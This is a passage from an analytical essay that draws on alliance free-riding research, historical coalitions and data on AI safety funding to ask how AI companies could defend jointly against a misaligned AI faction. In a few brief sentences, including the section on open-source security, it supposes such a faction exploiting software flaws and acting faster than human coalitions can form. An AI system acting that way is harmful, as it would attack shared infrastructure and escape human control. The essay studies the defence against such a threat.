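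Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-largest share, 7.7 per cent, while fighting an independence movement in its colony Angola. Without Portugal, the 1964 correlation rises to 0.73. Without the United States but with Portugal, it falls to 0.36, which is too low to be significant among 13 countries. Without either, it is 0.65, so the pattern holds among the other twelve allies. The sample is so small that one country's colonial war can change the result.

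The correlation between an ally's size and the share of income it spends on defence doesn't explain why large allies spend more. Plümper and Neumayer (2015) point out in *Free-riding in alliances* that the United States has troops in about 150 countries and most of the world's aircraft carriers. The United States would spend a larger share of its income on defence than Denmark even if NATO did not exist.

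The test also does not show that the allies spent too little in total. The alliance had fewer divisions than its official force goals called for, which is some evidence that they did, but Olson and Zeckhauser left open whether those goals were right.

Another comparison in the same paper is more persuasive because it involves the same countries under a different rule for paying. NATO's members shared the cost of common supply depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages, so each paid part of the cost of every addition. In 1960 the United States had 63 per cent of the members' combined income and 74 per cent of their combined military budgets, but paid only 37 per cent of these infrastructure costs. Smaller allies tended to spend a larger share of their income on the infrastructure than larger ones (a correlation of −0.538).

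The theory predicts this when allies share the cost of each unit, but cost sharing may not be the only reason for it. The facilities were all in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency and eventually became the property of the host country, so many of the smaller allies had selfish reasons to pay.

### All-out war and national interests

Olson and Zeckhauser say that burdens need not be lopsided in an all-out war, when a country may want so much more defence that it does not cut its own effort as an ally adds to the total. Britain, for example, maintained or even increased its war effort between 1941 and 1944, while the United States was mobilising. Even in such a war, the total would be too low as long as the allies would value more defence, because each would ignore what its spending was worth to the others.

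The model also assumes that armed forces serve only the alliance, which is rarely true. Portugal's troops in Angola served a purely national goal and may still have added to NATO's total strength. Allies that distrust each other may also build larger forces in case they fall out. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that less united allies may field larger forces but coordinate less well, and that the United States "should perhaps not hope for too much unity". Niou and Zeigler's model of rivalry within alliances later gave a similar result.

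### Why the pattern faded

The link between size and spending did not last. Sandler and Shimizu review five studies that together cover 1950 to 1999 in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*. After 1968, these studies found a significant correlation only for 1973. Plümper and Neumayer describe another study, by Oneal and Diehl, that still found a link after 1967, but only about a quarter as strong as before.

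The usual explanation is that defence spending came to buy something different. In the joint-product model, which Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, set out, one military budget produces several kinds of benefit:

- Nuclear deterrence is public within the alliance. Missiles that deter an attack on twelve allies can deter an attack on fifteen equally well.
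- Conventional forces are partly private. Tanks on a border protect the country behind it more than distant allies, and spreading them along a longer border leaves fewer at each point.
- Some forces benefit only the country that pays for them, such as British troops in the Falkland Islands.

A country gains less from relying on allies when more of the benefits of defence spending go only to the country that pays. Until 1967 NATO's strategy was to answer a Soviet attack with massive nuclear retaliation, which depended mainly on the United States. It then adopted "flexible response", meeting an attack with proportionate force and escalating only if necessary. This required conventional forces as well, and an ally that neglected its own might be attacked as the weak point.

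The timing roughly fits, but one of the studies in Sandler and Shimizu's review found that the correlation had been declining since 1961, so the new strategy can't be the whole explanation. A 1984 study by Murdoch and Sandler gives the explanation some separate support. It found that allies responded more positively to one another's spending after the change, as expected if their forces had become complementary.

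The joint-product model also affects which countries an alliance should admit. Sandler and Murdoch give the example of three square countries in a row, where each side costs 1 to defend. Separately they must guard 12 sides, but as an alliance they guard only 8, because their shared borders no longer need protection. The middle country can bargain for most of the saving, since there would be none without it. A distant ally with a long exposed border could be a burden.

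### How the measure changes the verdict

Sandler and Murdoch expected free-riding to return because NATO had turned to managing crises in places such as Bosnia. Stability there benefits every ally, whether or not it sends troops. Sandler and Shimizu tested this prediction for 1999 to 2010, and their results varied with the measure they used.

Olson and Zeckhauser's original measure showed little change. Richer allies did not spend a significantly larger share of their gross domestic product on defence in any of the twelve years.

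Each ally's share of NATO's total spending roughly matched its estimated share of the benefits until 2002, but not afterwards. The United States' share of spending rose from 56 per cent in 1999 to 68 per cent in 2010, with no comparable rise in its share of the benefits. Part of that increase came from spending on the "war on terror", including the war in Afghanistan.

The estimate of benefits is a crude average of an ally's shares of NATO's GDP, population, exposed borders and, in some versions, terrorist attacks. In 1999 Canada received 17 per cent of the benefits by this measure, largely because of its enormous coastline, but accounted for 2 per cent of the spending. Treating an empty Arctic shore like a border with a hostile army probably exaggerates Canada's free-riding. When Sandler and Shimizu compared spending with exposed borders alone, they found no significant mismatch in any year,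 which suggests that allies were still paying for their own protection.

A third measure combines military spending with foreign aid and contributions to United Nations peacekeeping. By this measure, richer allies did carry a larger burden in 2010, with a correlation of 0.54, and there are weaker signs of this from 2004. *An expanded investigation of alliance security free riding* also includes global health and environmental spending, and finds that some components encourage free-riding while others discourage it.

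A ranking of budgets as shares of GDP also gives Luxembourg as much weight as the United States, so it can obscure a case in which one very large ally pays more than its share and the rest show no pattern. An agreement between AI companies could run into the same problem. Rules based on revenue, computing power or the value of what each company has to lose would identify different free-riders.

### Do allies respond when the threat grows?

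Because levels of military spending reflect so many national interests, Plümper and Neumayer looked at changes instead. They estimated how 12 of the smaller allies adjusted their spending between 1956 and 1988 when the two superpowers adjusted theirs. They estimated two numbers for each ally. The first is how much the ally's spending growth rose when US spending growth rose by one percentage point. The second is how much it rose when Soviet spending growth rose by the same amount, in years when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. They call an ally a free-rider if the two numbers add up to less than 1.

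| Ally | Response to US growth | Response to Soviet growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Greece | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Netherlands | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 0.12 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Belgium | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
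| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Britain | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

By this definition every ally except Portugal was a free-rider, although the result for West Germany changes with the details of the model. Spending in Turkey, Belgium, the Netherlands and France grew more slowly when American spending grew faster, as Olson and Zeckhauser's theory predicts.

Free-riding was unrelated to an ally's size. Britain, one of the largest allies in the sample, had the lowest score. Geography mattered more. Allies next to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, tended to free-ride less, though Portugal was an exception to this pattern.

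The threshold of 1 is demanding, because a country with no allies to free-ride on might still respond to a 10 per cent rise in Soviet spending with a rise of only 5 per cent. Plümper and Neumayer also acknowledge that their method can be unfair to allies that started with high spending, since an ally that began with a tiny budget and kept pace would pass. The finding that allies near the enemy responded more is easier to accept than the claim that nearly everyone else was a free-rider.

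### Spending since 2014

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO's members agreed to spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence. The European allies and Canada together spent 1.40 per cent that year and 1.99 per cent in 2024, according to Euronews (2025). CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* reports that only three allies met the target in 2014 and seven in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine.

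At a summit in The Hague in 2025, the allies set a much higher target of 5 per cent by 2035. As NATO (2026) explains, at least 3.5 per cent must go to core defence, and up to 1.5 per cent can go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks. The second category is broad enough for governments to relabel spending they had planned anyway.

The latest official figures, from July 2026, show the European allies and Canada paying a much larger share of NATO's defence spending. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, puts their spending this year at about $634 billion, or 2.53 per cent of their GDP. That is 42.7 per cent of NATO's total, up from 30.3 per cent in 2021. The United States is on course to spend $850 billion. Tu.no's *Rapport* (2026) reports that the allies' spending rose by 11 per cent this year, after rising by 19 per cent the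 year before.

Lithuania (5.33 per cent), Estonia (5.11), Latvia (4.92), Poland (4.68) and Greece (3.65) now spend the most on defence relative to GDP, the measure that Olson and Zeckhauser used. The United States, the largest ally, no longer leads. It spends about 3.2 per cent, down from 3.71 per cent in 2014, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025) shows that Norway has also overtaken the United States in spending per head.

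The United States still pays more than its share of NATO's defence spending. It has 52 per cent of the alliance's GDP and recently accounted for 60 per cent of its spending, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. In proportion, the gap is not much smaller than it was in 1960.

The pure public-good model can't explain why Estonia spends 5 per cent of its GDP on defence. Under that model, Estonia should rely on the United States, because its own budget makes little difference to NATO's total. The joint-product model explains the spending better because it includes each country's private benefits, such as the protection that Estonian troops on the Russian border give Estonia first.

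### Threat, pressure or doubt

One explanation for the increase is that Russia became more dangerous. Four of the five biggest spenders are on NATO's eastern edge, and The National reports that the countries closest to Russia have raised spending faster. The timing also fits, because spending was already rising quickly before Donald Trump returned to the US presidency in January 2025. According to the German broadcaster DW, spending by the European allies and Canada rose by more than 19 per cent in both 2024 and 2025.

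Greece is the exception among the five. Sandler and Shimizu attributed its high spending in earlier years to its rivalry with Turkey, a fellow NATO member. Olson and Zeckhauser thought this kind of private quarrel could strengthen an alliance.

American pressure probably explains the size of the new target. Reuters' *Analysis-NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) says that the allies agreed to 5 per cent under pressure from Trump. Pressure also seems to explain the spending of many allies further from Russia. DW lists ten countries that first reported spending between 2.00 and 2.05 per cent of GDP in 2025. Such similar figures are more likely if the countries wanted to satisfy the United States at the lowest cost than if each had weighed the danger for itself. Revised data later put three of the ten, Czechia, Slovenia and Albania, below 2 per cent.

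A spending target can raise the spending of reluctant members, though mostly only up to the target. Spending figures may overstate how much the target adds to the common defence, because it rewards spending and not military strength. ICDS notes that European governments have cancelled major projects, including a joint combat aircraft, while their budgets were growing.

The allies may also doubt that the United States would defend them. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the US administration believes Europeans should take primary responsibility for their continent's conventional defence, and Trump has hinted at leaving NATO. The 2026 summit in Ankara took place amid disagreements over Iran and Greenland, according to Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026).

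Olson and Zeckhauser thought that a United States threat to punish its allies by withdrawing protection would have limited credibility, because the savings would be worthless if the Soviet Union took advantage. The threat is more believable from a president who openly questions the value of the alliance. Plümper and Neumayer argued that a dominant ally could eliminate free-riding only by credibly committing not to defend free-riders, and thought this impossible while the allies' interests were at least partly aligned.

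If doubt is driving the increase, that is evidence of past free-riding, because allies that spend more when they expect less help must have been relying on that help. They would be reacting to fear rather than actual cuts, since American spending has barely changed. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, rejects this reading and attributes the apparent free-riding to a Cold War bargain in which European allies agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. If so, they gave up something valuable that doesn't appear in any budget.

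The countries nearest to Russia would also lose the most if the United States withdrew, so their location does not show whether they spend more because they fear Russia or because they doubt the American commitment. The Russian threat best explains which members spend the most and why spending began to rise before Trump's second term. Pressure to meet NATO's target best explains why so many members spend about 2 per cent of GDP. How much doubt about the United States has added to spending is unknown.

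The response has also been slow. The European allies and Canada took ten years after the annexation of Crimea to reach a combined 2 per cent of GDP, and the deadline for 5 per cent is 2035, although ICDS notes that many official sources expect Russia to be able to challenge NATO long before then. An alliance can tolerate some delay when its enemy needs years to rebuild an army, but a misaligned AI faction might not need that long.

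## Coalitions in war and against rising powers

In a war, researchers can observe both who did the fighting and which side won, whereas peacetime budgets show only how allies share the burden.

### Free-riding in the Second Congo War

In 1998 Rwanda and Uganda backed a rebellion in the Democratic Republic of Congo against President Laurent Kabila, who got help from Angola, Zimbabwe and other states. The war officially ended in 2003, but fighting continued. *Networks in Conflict* (König, Rohner and colleagues, 2017) uses the conflict to estimate how much armed groups free-ride on their allies. It covers 80 groups between 1998 and 2010, including national armies, rebels and local militias.

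These groups did not form two united camps. Rwanda and Uganda started on the same side, but their armies fought each other around Kisangani in 1999 and 2000, and more than 600 civilians died. König and colleagues therefore classified each pair of groups as allies, enemies or neutral, using expert sources and records of who had fought alongside whom. The average group had 2.4 allies and 3 enemies.

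In their model, the groups compete for a prize such as territory or minerals, and each gets a share equal to its share of everyone's total strength. A group's strength is

own fighting + β × allies' fighting − γ × enemies' fighting

β measures how much an ally's fighting helps a group, compared with its own fighting, and γ how much an enemy's fighting harms it. If both are zero, this is the ordinary share formula. Each group decides alone how much to fight and bears the whole cost. In equilibrium it aims for a level of strength that depends on the pattern of alliances and enmities. When its allies fight more and so add to its strength, it cuts its own fighting by just enough to cancel the gain. The size of that cut therefore reveals β.

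König and colleagues measured each group's fighting by counting the violent clashes it took part in each year. In a simple comparison, a group's fighting was unrelated to its allies' fighting. But allies may fight more at the same time for a common reason, such as a joint offensive, which can hide free-riding.

They used rainfall to get around the problem. A group fights less when its home area gets more rain, because better harvests make fighters more expensive to recruit and roads turn to mud. Rain in an ally's area should affect a group's fighting only through the ally, once the analysis accounts for rain in the group's own area. That assumption would fail if droughts raised food prices across the country or drove refugees into other groups' areas. König and colleagues think both are unlikely, because Congo had little internal trade and only 0.7 per cent of migrants said they had fled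 a natural disaster.

In the study's preferred estimate, a group takes part in about 11 fewer clashes when its allies take part in 100 more, and in about 8 more when its enemies take part in 100 more. Fighting by neutral groups makes no difference, as the model predicts. In most other versions of the analysis, 100 more clashes by allies reduce a group's own by between 10 and 25, though the results are less stable with satellite measurements of rainfall. The count treats a skirmish and a major battle alike, but counting only battles hardly changes the estimate.

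König and colleagues' equation implies much less free-riding than the base contest model. If nine groups are all allied and one permanently adds 10 clashes a year, the other eight would together cut their fighting by about 5 clashes a year, ignoring any response from enemies. In the base model, they would cut it by the full 10. The cut is smaller because an ally's clash in Congo was worth only about a ninth as much to a group as one of its own. This was probably because each group was fighting largely over its own territory.

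Free-riding also leaves allies with some capacity in reserve. When König and colleagues simulated arms embargoes on single groups, the target typically fought 40 to 60 per cent less, but other groups fought more. Even the embargo on the most active rebel group reduced total fighting by only 3 per cent. A coalition that loses a member may likewise recover part of the loss as the others stop relying on it and do more themselves.

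### How coalition armies perform in battle

Coalitions win somewhat more often than armies that fight alone. In *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions*, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2022) examined 492 major battles from 62 wars between 1900 and 2003. Of the 984 sides in these battles, 228 were coalitions whose forces fought together on the same battlefield. Coalitions won almost 54 per cent of their battles, while armies fighting alone won 45 per cent. In *A century of coalitions in battle*, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2022) report that coalitions also suffered fewer casualties.

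These rates are hard to interpret because states choose when to fight together. They have the most reason to seek partners against a strong enemy, which lowers coalitions' success rate. If states called in partners only for battles they would have won 30 per cent of the time alone, a success rate of 54 per cent would mean partners added 24 percentage points, not 9. But states may also prefer to join a side that is already likely to win, which would make coalitions look more effective than they are.

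The comparison group is also misleading. At least 528 of the 756 lone forces were fighting another lone force, and only one side can win such a battle, so their success rate could not have been much above or below half. So coalitions' record against single opponents may be better than the nine-point gap suggests. But measuring how much disunity weakens a coalition would require comparing it with an equally large army under one government, and none of these figures does that.

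*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) uses a single model for both the decision to escalate a dispute and the fighting that may follow. In that model, a coalition's power is less than the sum of its members' power if they free-ride. Estimates from data on international disputes suggest that a country's population and economy affect its military effectiveness more than its type of government does.

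Experience of fighting together seems to matter a great deal. Coalitions in which at least two partners had recently fought a major battle together won nearly 60 per cent of the time, while other coalitions won only 40 per cent. Experience made no such difference for coalitions that included American forces or consisted entirely of democracies. Some of the gap may reflect survival, since partners could gain the experience earlier in the same war, and a coalition that collapsed after its first defeat could not. Still, a coalition of AI companies would start without any such experience, and Cappella Zielinski and Grauer doubt that exercises can fully replace it.

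### Unified command

At the start of the First World War, the British and French armies fought Germany without a common commander. The British war secretary, Lord Kitchener, told the commander of Britain's force in France that he was not under any allied general and should keep losses to a minimum because few reinforcements were available. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, thought he had authority over both armies. According to Cappella Zielinski and Grauer, this dispute delayed the Marne offensive of September 1914 and gave the Germans more time to prepare defences. The British commander then accepted Joffre's direction, but only for that battle.

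In 1918, when a German offensive threatened to defeat them, the Allies appointed a single commander, the French general Ferdinand Foch. Foch halted the advance and organised the counter-offensive that ended the war. Morey (2018) finds that coalitions in wars since 1816 succeeded more often when members surrendered more control over their forces.

It is unclear how much of this success is due to unified command, because Foch also received large American and British reinforcements. Members that trust each other or fear defeat may also be more willing both to accept a common commander and to fight hard. As with any delegation to one decision-maker, members can still free-ride when they decide how many troops to hand over.

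### Why states fail to unite

International relations scholars have long argued that states combine against any power that threatens to dominate them, and so prevent it from succeeding. Most of the evidence for this theory, known as balance-of-power theory, comes from modern Europe. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested it with eight case studies from elsewhere or from earlier periods, including the Assyrian Empire, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China. They concluded that this evidence contradicted much of the conventional wisdom. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and likewise rejected the idea that a balance is the normal state of international politics.

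The failure of balancing can also be self-reinforcing. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a history blog series, explains why using Rome's conquest of Italy. Most states gain from opposing the leading power while resistance still has a chance. Once resistance is hopeless, they do better by siding with that power and keeping some autonomy as its clients. If the leading power then suffers a setback, their interests can change back just as quickly.

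But domination by one state is not in itself evidence of free-riding. Apart from simple weakness, a state may stay out of a coalition for several reasons:

- **Free-riding.** It wants the enemy stopped but leaves the fighting to others, which international relations scholars call buck-passing. It would do more if the others did less.
- **Disagreement about the threat.** It thinks the danger is remote, or fears another state more. It would do little even if nobody else acted, but better information might change its mind.
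- **A separate deal.** The enemy offers it land, money or safety in return for staying out or changing sides. It may accept even if it knows exactly how dangerous the enemy is.

A state may also hold back because it doubts that its partners will fight. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) models a great power and its partners trying to deter an attack. In the model, whether free-riding or this doubt weakens deterrence depends on how dominant the great power is within the coalition. When war would be more worthwhile for the great power, its partners free-ride more but deterrence improves, so more free-riding does not always mean that a coalition is less safe.

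Separate deals can be a way of free-riding. In the earlier example of three allies who value winning at 60, 40 and 20, the ally who values it most provides the whole defence. Suppose that ally signs a neutrality pact with the opponent that both will keep. The middle ally then has to take over the defence, and the coalition's chance of winning falls from 50 to 40 per cent. But the first ally's expected payoff rises from 15 to 24 and the opponent's from 15 to about 22, so the opponent doesn't need to offer a bribe. The middle ally's payoff falls from 20 to about 6.

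### How Qin divided its opponents

Ancient China is the clearest case of a single power defeating a larger group of independent states. For more than three centuries, other states had checked every attempt at domination. Between 356 and 221 BC, the western state of Qin conquered all its main rivals: Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao. Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* explains how Qin succeeded.

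Qin started 51 of the period's 95 wars involving great powers and won 47 of those 51. According to Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the wars Qin started provoked only eight responses by alliances. Three of the eight alliances defeated Qin, which is a good record against a state that won all but six of the 56 wars it started or defended itself in. The six rivals attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars.

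For much of this period, the rivals did not agree that Qin was the main threat. Until about 288 BC, Qi was at least as powerful as Qin. In 284 BC an alliance crushed Qi, with Qin's encouragement. The states could act together, but had done so against the wrong enemy. Hui argues that Qin became the obvious threat only after Qi's defeat, when the other powers were already much weaker.

Separate deals with Qin caused much of the remaining damage to the coalitions against it. In 312 BC Qin offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (one *li* is about half a kilometre) to break its alliance with Qi. Chu accepted, received 6 *li*, and lost the war it then started in revenge. In 279 BC Zhao agreed to a peace that left Qin free to attack Chu, even though the threat from Qin was obvious by then. Zhao may have been free-riding on Chu's resistance, but it was also busy with its own conquests. Qin attacked Zhao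 17 years later and, unable to win by force, bribed officials to have Zhao's capable commander dismissed. Zhao then suffered a crushing defeat.

By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory of the Chinese states, and Han and Wei were giving up land without a fight. Yet ten years later the only anti-Qin alliance with a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Unified command made the coalition more effective, but it also meant that Qin could break it by removing one man. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, the king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

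Qin's success is weaker evidence for free-riding theory than it first appears. Misjudged threats, separate deals and the rivals' own wars explain most of these episodes at least as well as buck-passing. Qin was also unusually strong, and by the end even a perfectly united coalition might have lost to it. From 356 BC it introduced universal conscription, taxed nearly everything its people produced above subsistence, and promoted officials on merit. Hui considers such reforms the most important reason one state can come to dominate the rest.

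### The coalitions against Napoleon and the Axis

The coalitions that defeated Napoleon and the Axis took a long time to form, although historians usually cite their victories as proof that states can unite against a common danger. France had been fighting some of its neighbours since 1792, but Europe's other great powers, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia, did not all fight France at the same time until August 1813. They captured Paris less than eight months later.

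Before 1813 France usually faced only some of them at once. Prussia made a separate peace in 1795. In 1805, partly because it hoped to gain Hanover, it stayed neutral while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia. He crushed Prussia's army the following year. In 1812 Austria and Prussia supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia. They turned on France only after the invasion failed, which largely fits ACOUP's account of a stumbling leader.

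The allies then tried to prevent both free-riding and separate deals. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, when they were already close to victory, each of the four promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make peace alone, and Britain agreed to subsidise the others.

Hui gives several reasons why Napoleon failed where Qin succeeded. One is that revolutionary France alarmed all its neighbours at once, whereas for decades Qin looked like one ambitious state among several. Another is that France found conquered territory harder to absorb, because other European states had weaker administrations for it to take over. Hui considers the resistance to Napoleon much stronger than the resistance to Qin, though some scholars think even the resistance to Napoleon was weak.

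The coalition against Nazi Germany formed faster. In August 1939 the Soviet Union made a separate deal with Germany, a pact that divided Poland between them. It did not do this because it had misjudged who was strong. After France fell in June 1940, Britain and its empire fought for a year without another great power on their side. The Soviet Union joined the war when Germany invaded it in June 1941, and the United States joined when Japan attacked it that December. The main coalition took 27 months to assemble after the invasion of Poland.

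The Allied coalition won the Second World War without becoming a single army. Britain and the United States set up joint commands, but Soviet troops fought no significant battles alongside them, as Cappella Zielinski and Grauer note. From 1942, Soviet leaders pressed their partners to invade northern France and suspected them of letting the Soviet Union bear the losses, but the landing came only in June 1944. The western Allies pointed to shortages of landing craft and trained troops. A free-riding ally could have given the same reasons, so the delay alone doesn't show whether they were free-riding.

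In both cases the aggressor did much to unite its opponents. Napoleon invaded Russia while still at war with Britain, and the Axis attacked the Soviet Union and the United States without first defeating Britain. A more patient adversary could have kept making deals and fighting its opponents separately, as Qin did.

Geography also gave the eventual winners time. The sea protected Britain and the United States, and Russia could lose a great deal of territory and keep fighting. AI companies that rely on the same networks and software may have no comparable protection, so a coalition that forms only after the first attack could be too late.

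## What AI companies and governments do for common defence

AI companies, governments and donors already supply some of what a coalition would need against a misaligned faction. They pay for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. They also monitor AI agents, report incidents and repair widely used software. Only part of this spending is public.

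### Who pays for AI safety

Donors' spending is the best documented. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 11 funders, whose grants add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. The five largest are:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
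| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Many of these figures are guesses. The 2026 figure for Longview is double what it moved in the first half of the year, and the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving leaves out unpublished grants. Some money is also counted twice, because one funder gives through another.

Even so, donations have grown greatly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $40 million for 2019, counting only donors in the effective altruism movement, and another of $10 million to $50 million for all work on AI risk in 2020.

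Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplied more than 70 per cent of the 2025 total. It has about 70 staff working on AI safety, while the other ten funders have about 40 between them. Olson would have expected one very interested member to pay for most of the work.

Much less is known about the companies. None of the leading companies appears to publish how much it spends on safety research or on guarding its model weights, or how many people do this work. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible for that work less than a year later.

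*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a lab uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research, a figure taken from a scenario rather than a company's accounts. Gan notes that, according to one lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its computing costs went to work other than serving paying customers, but that share includes capability research as well as safety research. Even people inside a lab find the two hard to separate, because legitimate safety research can also make a model more capable.

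Governments pay for some of the testing. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for dangerous abilities, had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. Of the donors on the list, only Coefficient Giving gave more that year. Nobody seems to have added up what all governments spend.

### How much would be worth spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

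That is what removing the risk would be worth, not what anyone should spend, because spending may not remove much of it. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk, divided by the amount left for consumption, equals the product of three numbers:

- the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 per cent
- the risk itself
- the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption

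Jones's cautious figures for these are 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, which multiply to 1.8 per cent. In the full model, returns diminish and there is a single danger about ten years away. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of the ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67 per cent.

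| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations, but zero in a third, which happens when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. For example, with an initial risk of 0.1 per cent and everything else at the baseline, the best policy is to spend nothing.

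One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly 160 times what the 11 funders expect to give in 2026. Companies and governments would have to spend a vast amount to close that gap. The weakest part of the comparison is its assumption about how much money would help. Nobody knows how much of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and $290 billion could not buy a proportionate amount of good research next year because too few people can do it.

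Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a stronger conclusion, that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". They estimate that a planner serving all of humanity would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even using the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates. However, they assume that the payment would make AI certain to be safe. Society could be willing to pay that much even if no available measure would achieve this.

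Jones's answer can be read as what countries would spend if they decided together, and the same model can also show what happens when they decide separately. In the baseline, the first dollar spent brings benefits worth about $4.20. If nine equally large countries each decided alone and counted only their own citizens' lives, the country that spent the dollar would get about 47 cents of that. None of them would spend anything, although together they would want to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP. Even with only five equal countries, none would spend anything.

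Actual contributions are well above zero, so real donors and companies must either care about other people or get something else for their money.

### Pooled efforts among companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to cooperate on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its AI Safety Fund for outside researchers began with just over $10 million, a token contribution for companies of that size, and philanthropists provided part of it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that a single research organisation raised three times as much in 2025 from Coefficient Giving and other funders.

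The Forum's other main activity, which may be worth more, is sharing information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities under a 2025 agreement among its members. When a member fixes a problem because of this information, smaller developers benefit without paying for the Forum. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share or whether one or two of them supply most of the information.

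Programmes that look for flaws in shared software are easier to follow, because the software's maintainers usually publish the results. Much of the world's software is open source, which means anybody can use it for free, and a misaligned faction could exploit its flaws just as a criminal could. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, security firms audit such software. Alpha-Omega, which large technology companies finance, gives money and tools to projects that many others depend on. Both programmes helped with PHP, a programming language used by about 71 per cent of websites.

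### PHP2Shell

On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server. Two years earlier, a developer working for the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, had noticed the first signs of one of them while fixing another problem found in PHP's first outside security audit in years. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body, paid for that audit in 2024.

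The repair then stalled. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that each of the security team's possible fixes had a drawback. One kind would have broken existing programs, another could have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and a third required changes to many extensions written by other people. The team decided by consensus and was afraid of choosing wrongly. Nobody had yet found a way to exploit the flaw, so other work came first. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames it on how the team made decisions and on its lack of resources.

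The PHP Foundation was short of staff and money. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that it has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), published a week before the emergency release, describes a small group of volunteers and contractors and asks businesses for sponsorship. Millions of website owners give nothing, while the Foundation's donation page shows about 800 backers in a tier starting at $5 a month and about 70 supporters in one starting at $100.

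Help from AI companies and security firms changed the team's priorities. On 11 August the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. From then on, the repair was the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation. The Foundation says it could not have put several people on the problem full time without its existing funding. PHP Architect's *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* also credits that funding with preparing PHP for the emergency.

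A few large contributors therefore paid for much of the defence of a very large group, most of which paid nothing. The contributors had their own reasons to pay, although this looks like the exploitation of the great by the small. Finding a serious flaw advertises a security firm's skill or an AI company's model, and the companies also depend on a safe web.

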